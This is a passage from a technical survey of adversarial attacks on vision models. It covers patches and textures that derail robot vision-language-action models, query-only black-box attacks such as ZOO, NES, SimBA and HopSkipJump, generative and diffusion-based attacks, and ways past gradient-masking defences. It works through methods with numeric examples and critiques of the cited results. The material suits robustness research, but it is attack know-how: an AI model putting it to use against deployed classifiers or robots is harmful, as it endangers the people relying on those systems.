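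DRIFT needs access to the exact model. A patch computed on π0 made π0.5 fail at only 8.9% of tasks, and one computed on π0.5 made π0 fail at 24.7%. Tae and Lee describe the patch as a physical sticker, but in the reported tests they pasted it digitally into simulated images, always at the same place.

Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *UniTexture*, repaint a plate or bowl on the table instead. Like Athalye and colleagues, they render the object and pass the gradient back to its texture. Before the attack, they adjust the renderer's lighting and materials until the clean object looks the same as in the simulator, since the texture might otherwise exploit errors in the rendering. One texture then has to push the robot's movements upwards in ten different tasks. Average task success, over both objects and two sets of tasks, was as follows:

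| Surface of the object | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original texture | 78.0% | 97.5% |
| Random noise | 65.5% | 96.8% |
| UniTexture | 41.3% | 55.5% |

On OpenVLA, a model that outputs movements as a series of discrete tokens, random noise accounts for about a third of the drop in success, probably because the model has trouble with unfamiliar-looking objects. On π0.5, nearly all of the drop comes from the optimised texture. Making the robot fail was easier than controlling it. Dai and colleagues say the attack consistently moved actions towards the target, but in the test where OpenVLA's success fell furthest, to 25%, the measured shift was away from the target.

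*RefCloth* (2026) puts an adversarial pattern on a tablecloth, which stays in view of both robot cameras throughout a task. It computes the pattern using a version of OpenVLA and tests it on π0 and π0.5 in 40 simulated tasks. Each task is run with no cloth, with a plain cloth and with the adversarial cloth, to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the table.

An attacker may also have to act after seeing only the beginning of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compute a fixed patch from the first few frames and leave it in place for the rest of the task. They use the model's attention to find the parts of the picture most relevant to the instruction and put the patch there. They then optimise the patch to confuse the model about the target object and make the robot's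 path more curved. They report lower task success both in simulation and on real robots.

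## 2017–2026: attacks that use only the model's answers

Transfer attacks need no answers from the target, but they are unreliable when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports that when Liu and colleagues used several surrogates to attack the commercial service Clarifai, only 18% of their targeted examples worked. A query-only attack tests its changes on the target, which takes many queries. In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so a million queries cost about $2,400.

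### ZOO: measuring the gradient

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, kept the Carlini–Wagner attack but replaced backpropagation with measurement. To find the slope of the loss F for pixel value i, the attacker raises the value slightly, lowers it slightly and compares the two answers:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ (F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ changes only value i, and h is 0.0001. In the linear four-pixel model, with a larger h of 0.1, raising the first pixel gives a score of 2.4 and lowering it gives 1.6. The difference of 0.8, divided by 0.2, gives the correct slope of 4. Measuring all four slopes takes eight queries. Inception v3 accepts colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 268,203 values. One full gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

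The target returns probabilities, but the Carlini–Wagner loss uses logits, so Chen and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability. This introduces only rounding error, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits.

On large images, ZOO measures the slopes of only 128 values in each iteration, rather than the full gradient, and updates only those values. It also searches for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and enlarges it to cover the image. For difficult images, it later switches to finer grids and concentrates on regions where the perturbation has already grown.

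With the coarse grid alone, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. It used at most 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, per image and took about 20 minutes for each. The changes to the images had a mean ℓ2 norm of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. Chen and colleagues also made the network call a bagel a "grand piano", but this required the finer grids and more than 15,000 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries.

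On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the target on every image, with perturbations 11% larger than those of the white-box attack. Images made by running the Carlini–Wagner attack on a trained surrogate fooled the target 25.3% of the time. But ZOO needs a target that accepts unrounded pixel values, because the test change h is about 39 times smaller than one brightness level in an image file. Saving the test images as files would usually erase the difference between them.

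### NES: measuring along random directions

An attack can succeed with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, ran the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images. About half of the random signs are right by chance, so roughly 60% of all signs were correct.

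The attack in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. An early version appeared in December 2017 as *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017). NES changes all pixel values at once along a random direction u and measures the slope in that direction. For m directions, the estimate is

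g = (1/m) Σ uₖ · (F(x + σuₖ) − F(x − σuₖ)) / 2σ

where σ sets the size of the test changes. Take the linear four-pixel model again, whose true gradient is (4, −2, 1, 1), and suppose the attacker draws the directions (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The measured slopes are 6 and 4. Multiplying each direction by its slope and averaging gives (5, −1, −1, 5), which has three of the four signs right. A step of size ε along these signs lowers the score by 6ε, compared with 8ε for the true signs, and the estimate cost four queries instead of eight.

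The saving in queries is far larger on real images. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each gradient estimate and passed the estimates to PGD. With random target classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded against Inception v3 on 99.2% of 1,000 images. It needed a median of 11,550 queries, which would cost about $22 at Clarifai's price.

Some services return only a few of the highest scores, so an attacker can't measure the target class's score if it isn't among them. Ilyas and colleagues start from a photograph of the target class and gradually make it more like the original image while keeping the target class on the list. Given only the top label and its probability, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, the same method made Google Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog".

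NES depends on how smooth the target's loss is. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that NES's performance varied between networks, probably because its gradient estimates become unstable when the loss is less smooth.

### Bandits: reusing what earlier queries revealed

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES is nearly equivalent to least squares, a standard method for estimating an unknown vector from a few measurements, and that least squares is optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. But an attacker does know something about it, because gradients at successive steps of an NES attack had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes.

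The bandit attack uses new queries to correct its previous estimate of the slopes instead of starting again, and it gives all the pixels in a square tile the same slope. Tiles of 10 by 10 pixels, for example, would reduce the 268,203 unknown slopes of an Inception v3 input to 2,700. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns from the results of repeated choices.

The table gives untargeted results on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries:

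| Attack | Failures, ℓ∞ | Mean queries, ℓ∞ | Mean queries on images NES solved, ℓ∞ | Failures, ℓ2 | Mean queries, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, previous steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, previous steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

In the second row, the bandit attack, which reuses previous steps, has a slightly higher mean query count than NES under ℓ∞. This comparison is misleading because the mean covers only successful attacks, and the bandit attack also succeeds on difficult images where NES fails. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack needed 30% fewer queries.

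### Trying changes and keeping those that help

SimBA doesn't estimate a gradient. It uses a set of perpendicular directions of length 1 and tries them one at a time:

1. Pick an unused direction q at random and add εq to the image, where ε is a small step.
2. If the probability of the correct class falls, keep the change.
3. Otherwise try −εq, and leave the image as it was if that doesn't help either.

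*A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) points out that no two of these directions cancel each other, so the attack doesn't waste queries undoing earlier changes. Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared ℓ2 norm of the perturbation after T steps of size ε is at most Tε² (*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). With steps of 0.2, a hundred accepted changes give a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2.

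Each direction can be a single pixel value or a smooth wave pattern from the discrete cosine transform, which image compression also uses. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), SimBA needed a median of 944 queries on ImageNet with single pixel values and 582 with low-frequency waves. The waves were faster on most images but still failed on about 2% after 60,000 queries, while single pixel values eventually succeeded on every image. A few difficult images raised the mean for waves to 1,283 queries, more than twice the median.

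GenAttack (Alzantot and colleagues, 2019) keeps a population of altered images. A genetic algorithm gives images with better scores a higher chance of becoming parents, combines the parents' perturbations and adds random changes. One bad change therefore need not ruin the search, but the attacker has to query the target for every image in every generation. AutoZOOM reduced queries in a different way, by using ZOO's measurements to search a compressed space learned by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) report in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that this cut ZOO's queries by 93%.

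Square Attack (2020) keeps a single image and makes much larger changes. In its ℓ∞ version, it picks a random square, moves each colour throughout the square to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and keeps the change only if the loss improves. The squares shrink during the attack. A first square covering 5% of a 224 by 224 image would be about 50 pixels wide. Moving so many neighbouring values together probably works for the same reason as the tiles in the bandit attack.

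Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, tested Square Attack with only 500 queries per ImageNet image and a stated ℓ∞ budget of 32/255. It fooled a ResNet-50 on 98% of images but ViT-B, a vision transformer, on only 26%. In the score-based results below, NES had a harder task than the other attacks because only NES had to make the model predict a chosen class.

| Attack | Target | Perturbation | Success rate | Queries per image |
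|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Inception v3 | Mean ℓ2 norm 1.20 | 88.9% | At most 384,000 |
| NES, targeted | Inception v3 | ℓ∞, at most 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | ℓ∞ budget | 95.4% | Mean 1,117, at most 10,000 |
| SimBA with waves | ImageNet classifier | Mean ℓ2 norm 3.06 | 97.8% | Median 582, at most 60,000 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, at most 32/255 | 98% | At most 500 |
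| Square Attack | ViT-B | ℓ∞, at most 32/255 | 26% | At most 500 |

### When the model returns only a label

A small change to an image usually leaves its label unchanged, so a decision-based attack can't measure slopes directly. To replace the missing score, Ilyas and colleagues added slight random noise to the current image 50 times and measured the share of noisy copies that received the target label. They used this share as a probability in NES. Each measurement required 50 queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images.

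Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in December 2017, works without a score. It starts from an image the model already labels differently from the original, such as the original with heavy noise added or a photograph of the target class. It then alternates between a random step along the boundary between the classes and a small step towards the original, and rejects any step that restores the correct label. It uses many queries on steps that it rejects.

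HopSkipJump (2020) chooses its direction more carefully. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes it as a combination of random sampling and binary search. The linear four-pixel model can illustrate the three steps in each round. The original image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is a "cat", and the attacker starts from (0.4, 1, 0, 0.1), which the model classifies as a "dog". The ℓ2 distance between them is 0.84.

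The attacker finds the boundary by binary search. Each time, the attacker mixes the two images, asks for the label, and uses the answer to halve the interval that must contain the boundary. The table shows the score only for explanation, since the attacker can't see it.

| Query | Share of the original in the mixture | Score | Label | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | Cat | 0 to 0.5 |
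| 2 | 0.25 | −0.03 | Dog | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.31 | Cat | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.14 | Cat | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 0.06 | Cat | 0.25 to 0.28125 |

The attacker keeps the mixture at the "dog" end of the interval, (0.45, 0.875, 0.125, 0.2). Its distance from the original is 0.63.

**Estimating the normal.** The normal is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. To estimate it, the attacker makes small random changes to the new image, adds up those that leave it a "dog" and subtracts those that make it a "cat". Suppose the changes are 0.05 times the directions (1, 1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and the labels are "cat", "dog" and "cat". Adding the second direction and subtracting the other two gives (−3, 1, −1, −1). This estimate has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true normal, (−4, 2, −1, −1). Three labels would rarely give such a close estimate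 for a real image with thousands of values. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, HopSkipJump used 100 samples per estimate.

The attacker then steps along the estimated normal, away from the "cat" side. A step of (−0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) gives (0.15, 0.975, 0.025, 0.1), which increases the distance from the original to 0.90. But a new binary search from there reaches the boundary at a distance of about 0.50. More rounds would bring the image closer to the shortest possible distance, 0.43.

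Both attacks begin with an image that already fools the model, so their success rates mean little unless reported with the distance from the original image. Researchers have since used programs to design decision-based attacks automatically.

### General-purpose optimisers as attackers

Zarzecki and Arabas wanted hard test problems for metaheuristics, general search methods such as evolutionary algorithms. These methods are useful when a problem has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve. To show that attacks have this property, Zarzecki and Arabas wrote a simple search that raises random pixel values until the label changes, then reduces each change as far as possible while keeping the others fixed. Runs with different random numbers ended in different perturbations.

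This experiment doesn't establish the claim, because different runs of the same search would give different results even on a problem with a single optimum. Suppose a linear classifier changes its label once the increases to two pixels add up to 0.2. One run may put all of the increase on the first pixel and another on the second. Neither run can reduce its change any further, but both miss the smallest ℓ2 perturbation, which raises each pixel by 0.1. The PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues are better evidence, because they ended at many separate peaks of the loss.

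Zarzecki and Arabas then tested seven metaheuristics: a classical evolutionary algorithm, four versions of differential evolution, the Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. Each ran for up to 500 iterations with a population of 500 perturbations, which allows 250,000 evaluations per run. The objective rewarded a low probability for the correct class and, in most tests, penalised the size of the perturbation.

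The budget had the largest effect. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, almost every attack on CIFAR-10 failed and none succeeded on ImageNet. At 0.2, 34 of the 35 combinations of method and penalty fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on more than half of the images, but only 10 did at 0.1. Zarzecki and Arabas nevertheless write that most methods fooled it on the majority of images at both budgets. Even 0.1 is more than three times the common budget of 8/255. The methods did better on ImageNet at 0.1, where six of the seven succeeded on 80% to 90% of images with a light penalty. The steps between the reported percentages suggest that the tests used only 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images.

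The searches also contributed less than these rates suggest. Without a size penalty, all successes on CIFAR-10 came in the first iteration, so the initial random noise had already fooled the classifier. Adding a light penalty at a budget of 0.1 raised the success rate of basic differential evolution from 29% to 60%, which is surprising because the penalty doesn't reward a wrong answer. Zarzecki and Arabas suggest that it guides the search towards smaller perturbations that still cross the boundary, but the successful perturbations were slightly larger on average with the penalty. The experiments include no specialised attack such as Square Attack, so they can't show whether metaheuristics use queries well.

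### Contract And Conquer: what the guarantee covers

None of these attacks promises to find an adversarial example. Chistyakova and Pautov claim such a guarantee for Contract And Conquer, which combines queries with a surrogate:

1. Choose the 299 images closest to the original from a random sample of 10,000, query the target on these and the original, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
2. Use MI-FGSM to find an adversarial example for the surrogate within the budget ε.
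3. Query the target with this image, and stop if it gives the same wrong label as the surrogate.
4. Otherwise add the image and the target's answer to the training data, shrink the search region around the image, and train the surrogate again.

The attack succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images against both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, using only the models' labels and about 500 queries per image. On ResNet-50, its mean ℓ∞ distance was 0.153, compared with 0.180 for GeoDA, another decision-based attack, and 0.361 for HopSkipJump. On ViT-B, PAR, an attack designed for transformers, achieved a smaller ℓ2 distance (38.8 against 49.3) with a third fewer queries, but its ℓ∞ distance was much larger. The distances seem to use a pixel scale twice as wide as usual, since Square Attack's limit of 32/255, or 0.125, appears as 0.250. Comparing distances with Square Attack is also unfair, because that attack uses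 its whole budget and does not minimize the perturbation.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- In every round, the attack on the surrogate succeeds within the shrinking region.
- The surrogate agrees with the target on all its training images, and half the gap between its top two scores is always more than a fixed amount η.
- A number γ limits how fast the surrogate's scores can change as the image changes.

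Each round shrinks the distance between successive attempts by at least a factor t, so after k rounds the distance is at most tᵏε. Once it falls below η/γ, the surrogate must give two successive attempts the same label. This label is wrong, because the newer attempt fools the surrogate. The surrogate learned the older attempt's label from the target, so the older attempt had already fooled the target.

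The argument is valid, but its first assumption excludes targets that have no adversarial example within the budget, which is the case that matters most for testing a defence. Such a target labels every attempt correctly, and the surrogate learns these labels. Once the region is small enough, the surrogate must also label every image in it correctly, so the attack on the surrogate has to fail. Chistyakova and Pautov say that a suitable surrogate can satisfy the assumptions, but no surrogate can satisfy all of them for such a target. The guarantee therefore applies only to targets that have an adversarial example within the budget, and the attacker can't know in advance whether a target has one.

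The guarantee can also require more rounds than the query limit allows. With the experiments' settings of t = 0.99 and ε = 0.125, and assuming η = 0.25, it would require 161 rounds for γ = 10 and 390 for γ = 100. In the ImageNet tests, 300 of the 500 queries went into the first training set. The attack tried ten images per round, so the remaining 200 queries allowed only 20 rounds.

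## 2017–2026: attacks made with generative models

Apart from universal perturbations and reusable patches, the attacks described so far require a new search for every image. Attackers can use a generative model, a neural network that outputs images, in two ways. They can train a network once to output perturbations, so that each new image needs only one forward pass instead of a new search. Or they can take a model that already generates realistic pictures and search its possible outputs for one that the classifier gets wrong.

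### Training a network to produce the attack

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to turn any image into one that a classifier f assigns to a target class t. The training minimises this sum over the training images by adjusting the weights of g:

Σ ( β‖g(x) − x‖₂ + ‖f(g(x)) − r(f(x), t)‖₂ )

Here f(x) stands for the classifier's probabilities. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second compares the classifier's output with a desired output r, which is the list of probabilities with the target's raised to 1.5 times the highest one and the whole list then rescaled to add up to 1. If the classifier gives "cat", "dog" and "ship" the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the target is "ship", r is 0.36, 0.10 and 0.54. "Cat" stays in second place, which pushes the network to change the image no more than necessary.

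The classifier's weights stay fixed, but the gradient passes through the classifier to the weights of the generator g. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier.

The first drawback of these fast networks is the training they need. Each ImageNet network trained for 6,400 steps with 20 images per step, which required 128,000 gradients through the classifier, and it served only one target class. A ten-step iterative attack could process 12,800 images with the same number of gradients. The trained network therefore saves computation only for an attacker with many images and one target, though it also helps an attacker who will lose access to the classifier or must respond within milliseconds.

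Success rates also varied. Networks that redrew the whole picture made the classifier output the target class for 57% to 92% of ImageNet images. Networks that only added a perturbation succeeded on 43% to 86% of images for three target classes but almost never for "volcano", even though Baluja and Fischer had tuned the training settings on that class alone. These networks added nearly the same pattern to every photograph.

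The attacks also transferred poorly. Networks trained against one MNIST classifier reached the target 82.5% of the time on that classifier but only 8% to 29% of the time on four others, one of which had the same architecture. Training against three classifiers at once raised the rates on the other two to 35% and 64%. Later generators transferred better, according to *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). Wang and colleagues treat generative attacks as one of six classes of transfer attack.

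### Fixing the budget

Baluja and Fischer's loss discourages large changes but sets no limit. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, added one by multiplying the network's output by

min(1, ε / ‖g(x)‖ₚ)

If the largest change is 25 brightness levels and the budget is 10, the attack scales every change to 40% of its size. It then adds the result to the image and clips the sum to the valid range. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) describes a similar attack that includes the distance in the loss instead.

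When pixel changes were limited to 10 levels, the perturbations made Inception v3 choose the target class for 89.1% of images, averaged over ten targets. Each perturbation took 0.28 milliseconds to compute, while the Carlini–Wagner attack could take minutes.

The same design produces a universal perturbation if the network receives a fixed random pattern instead of a photograph. Under the ℓ2 budget that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used, these perturbations changed more of VGG-19's labels than theirs did (94.9% against 84.5%) but fewer of ResNet-152's (79.5% against 88.5%).

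On VGG-16, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the universal perturbation changed 83.7% of labels, while the network that could adapt its output to each photograph changed only 80.8%. That network could have matched the universal perturbation by ignoring its input, so its training must have missed a better solution. Another drawback of fast, single-pass generation is therefore that the network can't refine its output for each image, as an iterative attack can.

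### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, borrowed more from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In AdvGAN, the generator G outputs a perturbation and minimises

L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

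L_adv is the Carlini–Wagner logit difference. L_GAN falls when the discriminator classifies altered images as real. The last term penalises only the amount by which the perturbation's norm exceeds c.

On MNIST, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator and 91.1% without it. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried a similar addition for universal perturbations and got worse results. Once trained, AdvGAN altered 1,000 images in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than three hours for an optimisation-based attack.

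Xiao and colleagues also attacked models whose gradients they couldn't compute. They first trained a surrogate model on the target's outputs. Then they alternated between training the generator to fool the surrogate and updating the surrogate with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images. Against a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when the surrogate was trained only once.

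AdvGAN had modest success against defences, though its paper claims high success. Perturbations made without knowledge of the defence fooled adversarially trained networks on 6% to 19% of MNIST images and 14% to 29% of CIFAR-10 images, usually more than the two rival attacks did. In a white-box test, AdvGAN reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 88.9%, about the same as the 89.3% that PGD had reached with 20 random starts.

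### Searching a generator's latent space

An ordinary GAN generator turns a list of random numbers z, called a latent vector, into a picture. Nearby vectors usually give similar pictures, so an attacker can search this latent space instead of changing pixels directly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generator g(z, y) that produces an image of a requested class y. The attack needs no original photograph. It looks for an "unrestricted adversarial example", meaning any realistic image that the classifier labels differently than people do.

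The attack picks a random starting vector z⁰ with m entries and solves

minimise −log P_f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · (1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log P_c(y | g(z, y)) over z

P_f is the attacked classifier's probability for the wrong class t. The second term lets each entry of z move freely by up to ε and penalises any movement beyond that. If ε is 0.1 and an entry moves from 0.30 to 0.55, the excess is 0.15. Without this term, every search for a class might end at the same picture. The last term uses a second classifier, c, to check that the picture still shows y. Backpropagation carries the gradient from both classifiers through the generator to z. A small change to z can alter the slant or thickness of every stroke in a digit, which may change many pixels by a large amount.

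Song and colleagues tested the attack on two MNIST networks with certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the answer on certain images. For the stronger network, the proof showed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on at most 5.8% of images. The latent search generated digits that this network misclassified, and people recognised 88.8% of them as the intended digit. This does not contradict the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

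The search can work without the classifier's gradient. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) introduces Latent-HSJA, which adapts the decision-based HopSkipJump attack to the latent vectors of StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic images.

### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model draws a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time, which gives an attacker many chances to intervene. Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, do this with an existing diffusion model that needs no further training. To create an image of class y that a classifier f labels t, each step works as follows:

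1. The diffusion model predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the label y and once without. The attack exaggerates the difference between the two predictions to strengthen the features of y, removes part of the predicted noise and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result x̄.
2. The attack computes the classifier's gradient at x̄ and moves the image towards the target class: x̃ = x̄ + σ² · s · ∇log P_f(t | x̄).
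3. If the result should resemble a given photograph, the attack adds a matching amount of noise to that photograph and blends it in. A mask gives the photograph more weight in regions that matter most for recognising y.

In step 2, s is fixed at 0.3, and σ² is the variance of the fresh noise, which shrinks as the picture becomes clearer. If the gradient at one pixel value is 2, the attack changes that value by 0.012 when σ² is 0.02 and by 0.00006 when σ² is 0.0001. Later denoising steps can smooth away parts of the change that don't fit a natural picture.

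The attack uses the classifier's gradient again after the last step. It adds noise to the finished image, shifts the noisy version along the gradient computed on the image without noise, and starts another round from the result. With 1,000 steps and three rounds, one image can take about 3,000 classifier gradients and 6,000 noise predictions, while a trained perturbation generator needs one forward pass.

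The gradient in step 2 may be unreliable, because the classifier learned from clean photographs and x̄ is still noisy. Huang and Tang make this point when they adapt the attack to face recognition. There they first estimate the finished picture and compute the gradient on that estimate, but they don't do this for classifiers.

The table compares ScoreAdv with AdvAD, another diffusion-based attack, and with a norm-limited attack that combines transfer methods, including momentum, resizing and blurred gradients. All three used ResNet-50 as the surrogate. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original photograph, and an identical image scores 1.

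| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | ViT-B | Mixer-B | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvAD | 98.6% | 37.6% | 14.1% | 31.7% | 0.887 |
| ScoreAdv | 97.6% | 46.7% | 40.1% | 65.3% | 0.832 |
| Norm-bounded combination | 99.7% | 51.3% | 44.8% | 64.3% | 0.682 |

AdvAD beats ScoreAdv on ResNet-50 and in SSIM, although Huang and Tang write that ScoreAdv is consistently superior in both success and image quality. ScoreAdv's success rate is two to five percentage points lower than the norm-bounded combination's on three of the four networks, but its SSIM is much higher. The loss in success is fairly small for the improvement in image quality, at least as measured by SSIM.

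ScoreAdv was also more resistant than PGD to DiffPure, the defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. Cleaning lowered ScoreAdv's success rate by 18.7 percentage points and PGD's by 51.2. ScoreAdv's images probably contain less for DiffPure to remove because a diffusion model generated them.

### Natural-looking patches

Most optimised patches are garish, and a person wearing one attracts attention. In 2021, Hu and colleagues searched a GAN's latent space for patches that look like ordinary pictures. Such an attack generates a patch G(z) from a latent vector z, pastes it into training photographs as in other patch attacks, and runs the detector. The gradient of the detection loss passes back through the patch and the generator to z. The search must keep z near the values used to train the generator, because extreme values tend to give distorted pictures. Later versions replace the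 GAN with a diffusion model and can add the detector's gradient during denoising, much as ScoreAdv adds the classifier's.

Requiring a patch to look natural restricts the attacker. A colour patch of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 values, while a latent vector z may have only 512. A pixel-by-pixel search could in principle find any patch the generator can produce, so the best natural-looking patch cannot beat the best unrestricted one on the same loss. How much weaker the attack becomes depends on how far z may move. A tight limit keeps the picture convincing but leaves fewer patches to choose from.

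For these patches, "natural" means only that the patch looks inconspicuous. A person with a picture of a dog on their shirt is still a person, so a detector that misses them is wrong however much the patch has changed. An attack that redraws the whole image may change what the image shows, so a different answer from the model may not be an error.

### Does the image still deserve its label?

A faint perturbation doesn't change what a photograph shows, so the correct answer stays the same. In an unrestricted attack, the correct answer is whatever the generator was supposed to draw. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) states the assumption behind latent search, which is that a perfect generator always draws the requested class.

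Real generators make mistakes, and the search can select for them. Suppose a generator given the label "1" draws something closer to a 7 in 2% of cases. A good classifier labels these pictures "7", so an attack that looks for disagreement with the label "1" will tend to find them, even though the classifier is right. The second classifier in Song and colleagues' loss should prevent this, but *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that an image can satisfy that classifier without looking realistic to people, so people still have to check the images.

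Song and colleagues had five online workers label each digit or mark it as not legitimate, and used the majority answer. The majority was right on 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits and chose the intended label for 86.6% or 88.8% of the adversarial digits, depending on the network attacked. For the digit 1, the rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so about half of those images were not valid adversarial examples. Having workers label random images from the same generator would show how much of this mismatch came from the adversarial search rather than from the generator itself.

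In Baluja and Fischer's experiments, too, fooling the classifier became easier because the original digit was disappearing. When they applied ten networks separately to each of 1,000 digits, all ten succeeded on 283. That number rose to 741 when they applied the networks one after another, but most of the digits were no longer recognisable by the ninth.

Other tests of naturalness don't settle the question. Xiao and colleagues showed people pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But most attacks would be hard to see at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 used here, and the test didn't compare this attack with any others.

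Huang and Tang rely on automatic metrics. Besides SSIM and LPIPS, they use FID, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, and PSNR, which reflects the average pixel difference. ScoreAdv's PSNR of 30.8 corresponds to a typical change of about 7/255, and PGD's 23.9 to about 16/255, the usual limit for transfer attacks. None of these four metrics measures how a person would label the picture.

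In ScoreAdv's tests on LFW, a set of face photographs, FaceNet matched the adversarial images to the target person 83.9% of the time, even though they were computed on a different face-recognition network. The best rival attack reached 26.3%. ScoreAdv may have found a weakness that the networks share, or it may have drawn faces that really look like the target, in which case FaceNet was right to match them. A high transfer rate fits both explanations, and only human judgements of the faces could distinguish between them.

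## 2018–2026: how attacks came to be tested

Defensive distillation had stopped gradient attacks by making the gradient vanish, while the adversarial examples stayed where they were. Researchers call this gradient masking, and within two years it had become common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, but seven relied on gradients that were useless to the attack. The paper describes three causes:

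- A step in the defence has no derivative, or rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic spoil it.
- The defence changes the image or the network at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- The defence runs a network many times in a row, and the gradient through this long chain shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

A gradient attack is probably failing if a test breaks any of these rules. The attack should do at least as well as one that doesn't use gradients, and many steps should do at least as well as one. A larger budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring it to 100%, because the attacker can then replace the whole picture. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses. The defended network of Goodfellow and colleagues showed a sign of this problem in 2014, when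 examples made from an ordinary network fooled it more often than examples made from the defended network itself.

### Replacing a step on the backward pass

If one step of a defence has no usable derivative, the attacker can replace it with a similar step that has one. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Only the backward pass uses the substitute, so the model's outputs stay the same. Many defences clean the image x with a function g that changes it very little. For these, the substitute can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1, so the attacker uses the gradient of the classifier f at the cleaned image g(x).

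Suppose the linear four-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. The image (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) still has a score of 2, but rounding removes any very small change to a pixel, so the true gradient is 0 and PGD leaves the image unchanged. BPDA ignores the rounding on the backward pass and gets the gradient (4, −2, 1, 1). With steps of 0.02, the first two steps don't change the score. The third gives (0.54, 0.56, 0.44, 0.44), which rounds to (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and lowers the score to 1.2. After 13 steps the score is −0.4 and the label is "dog".

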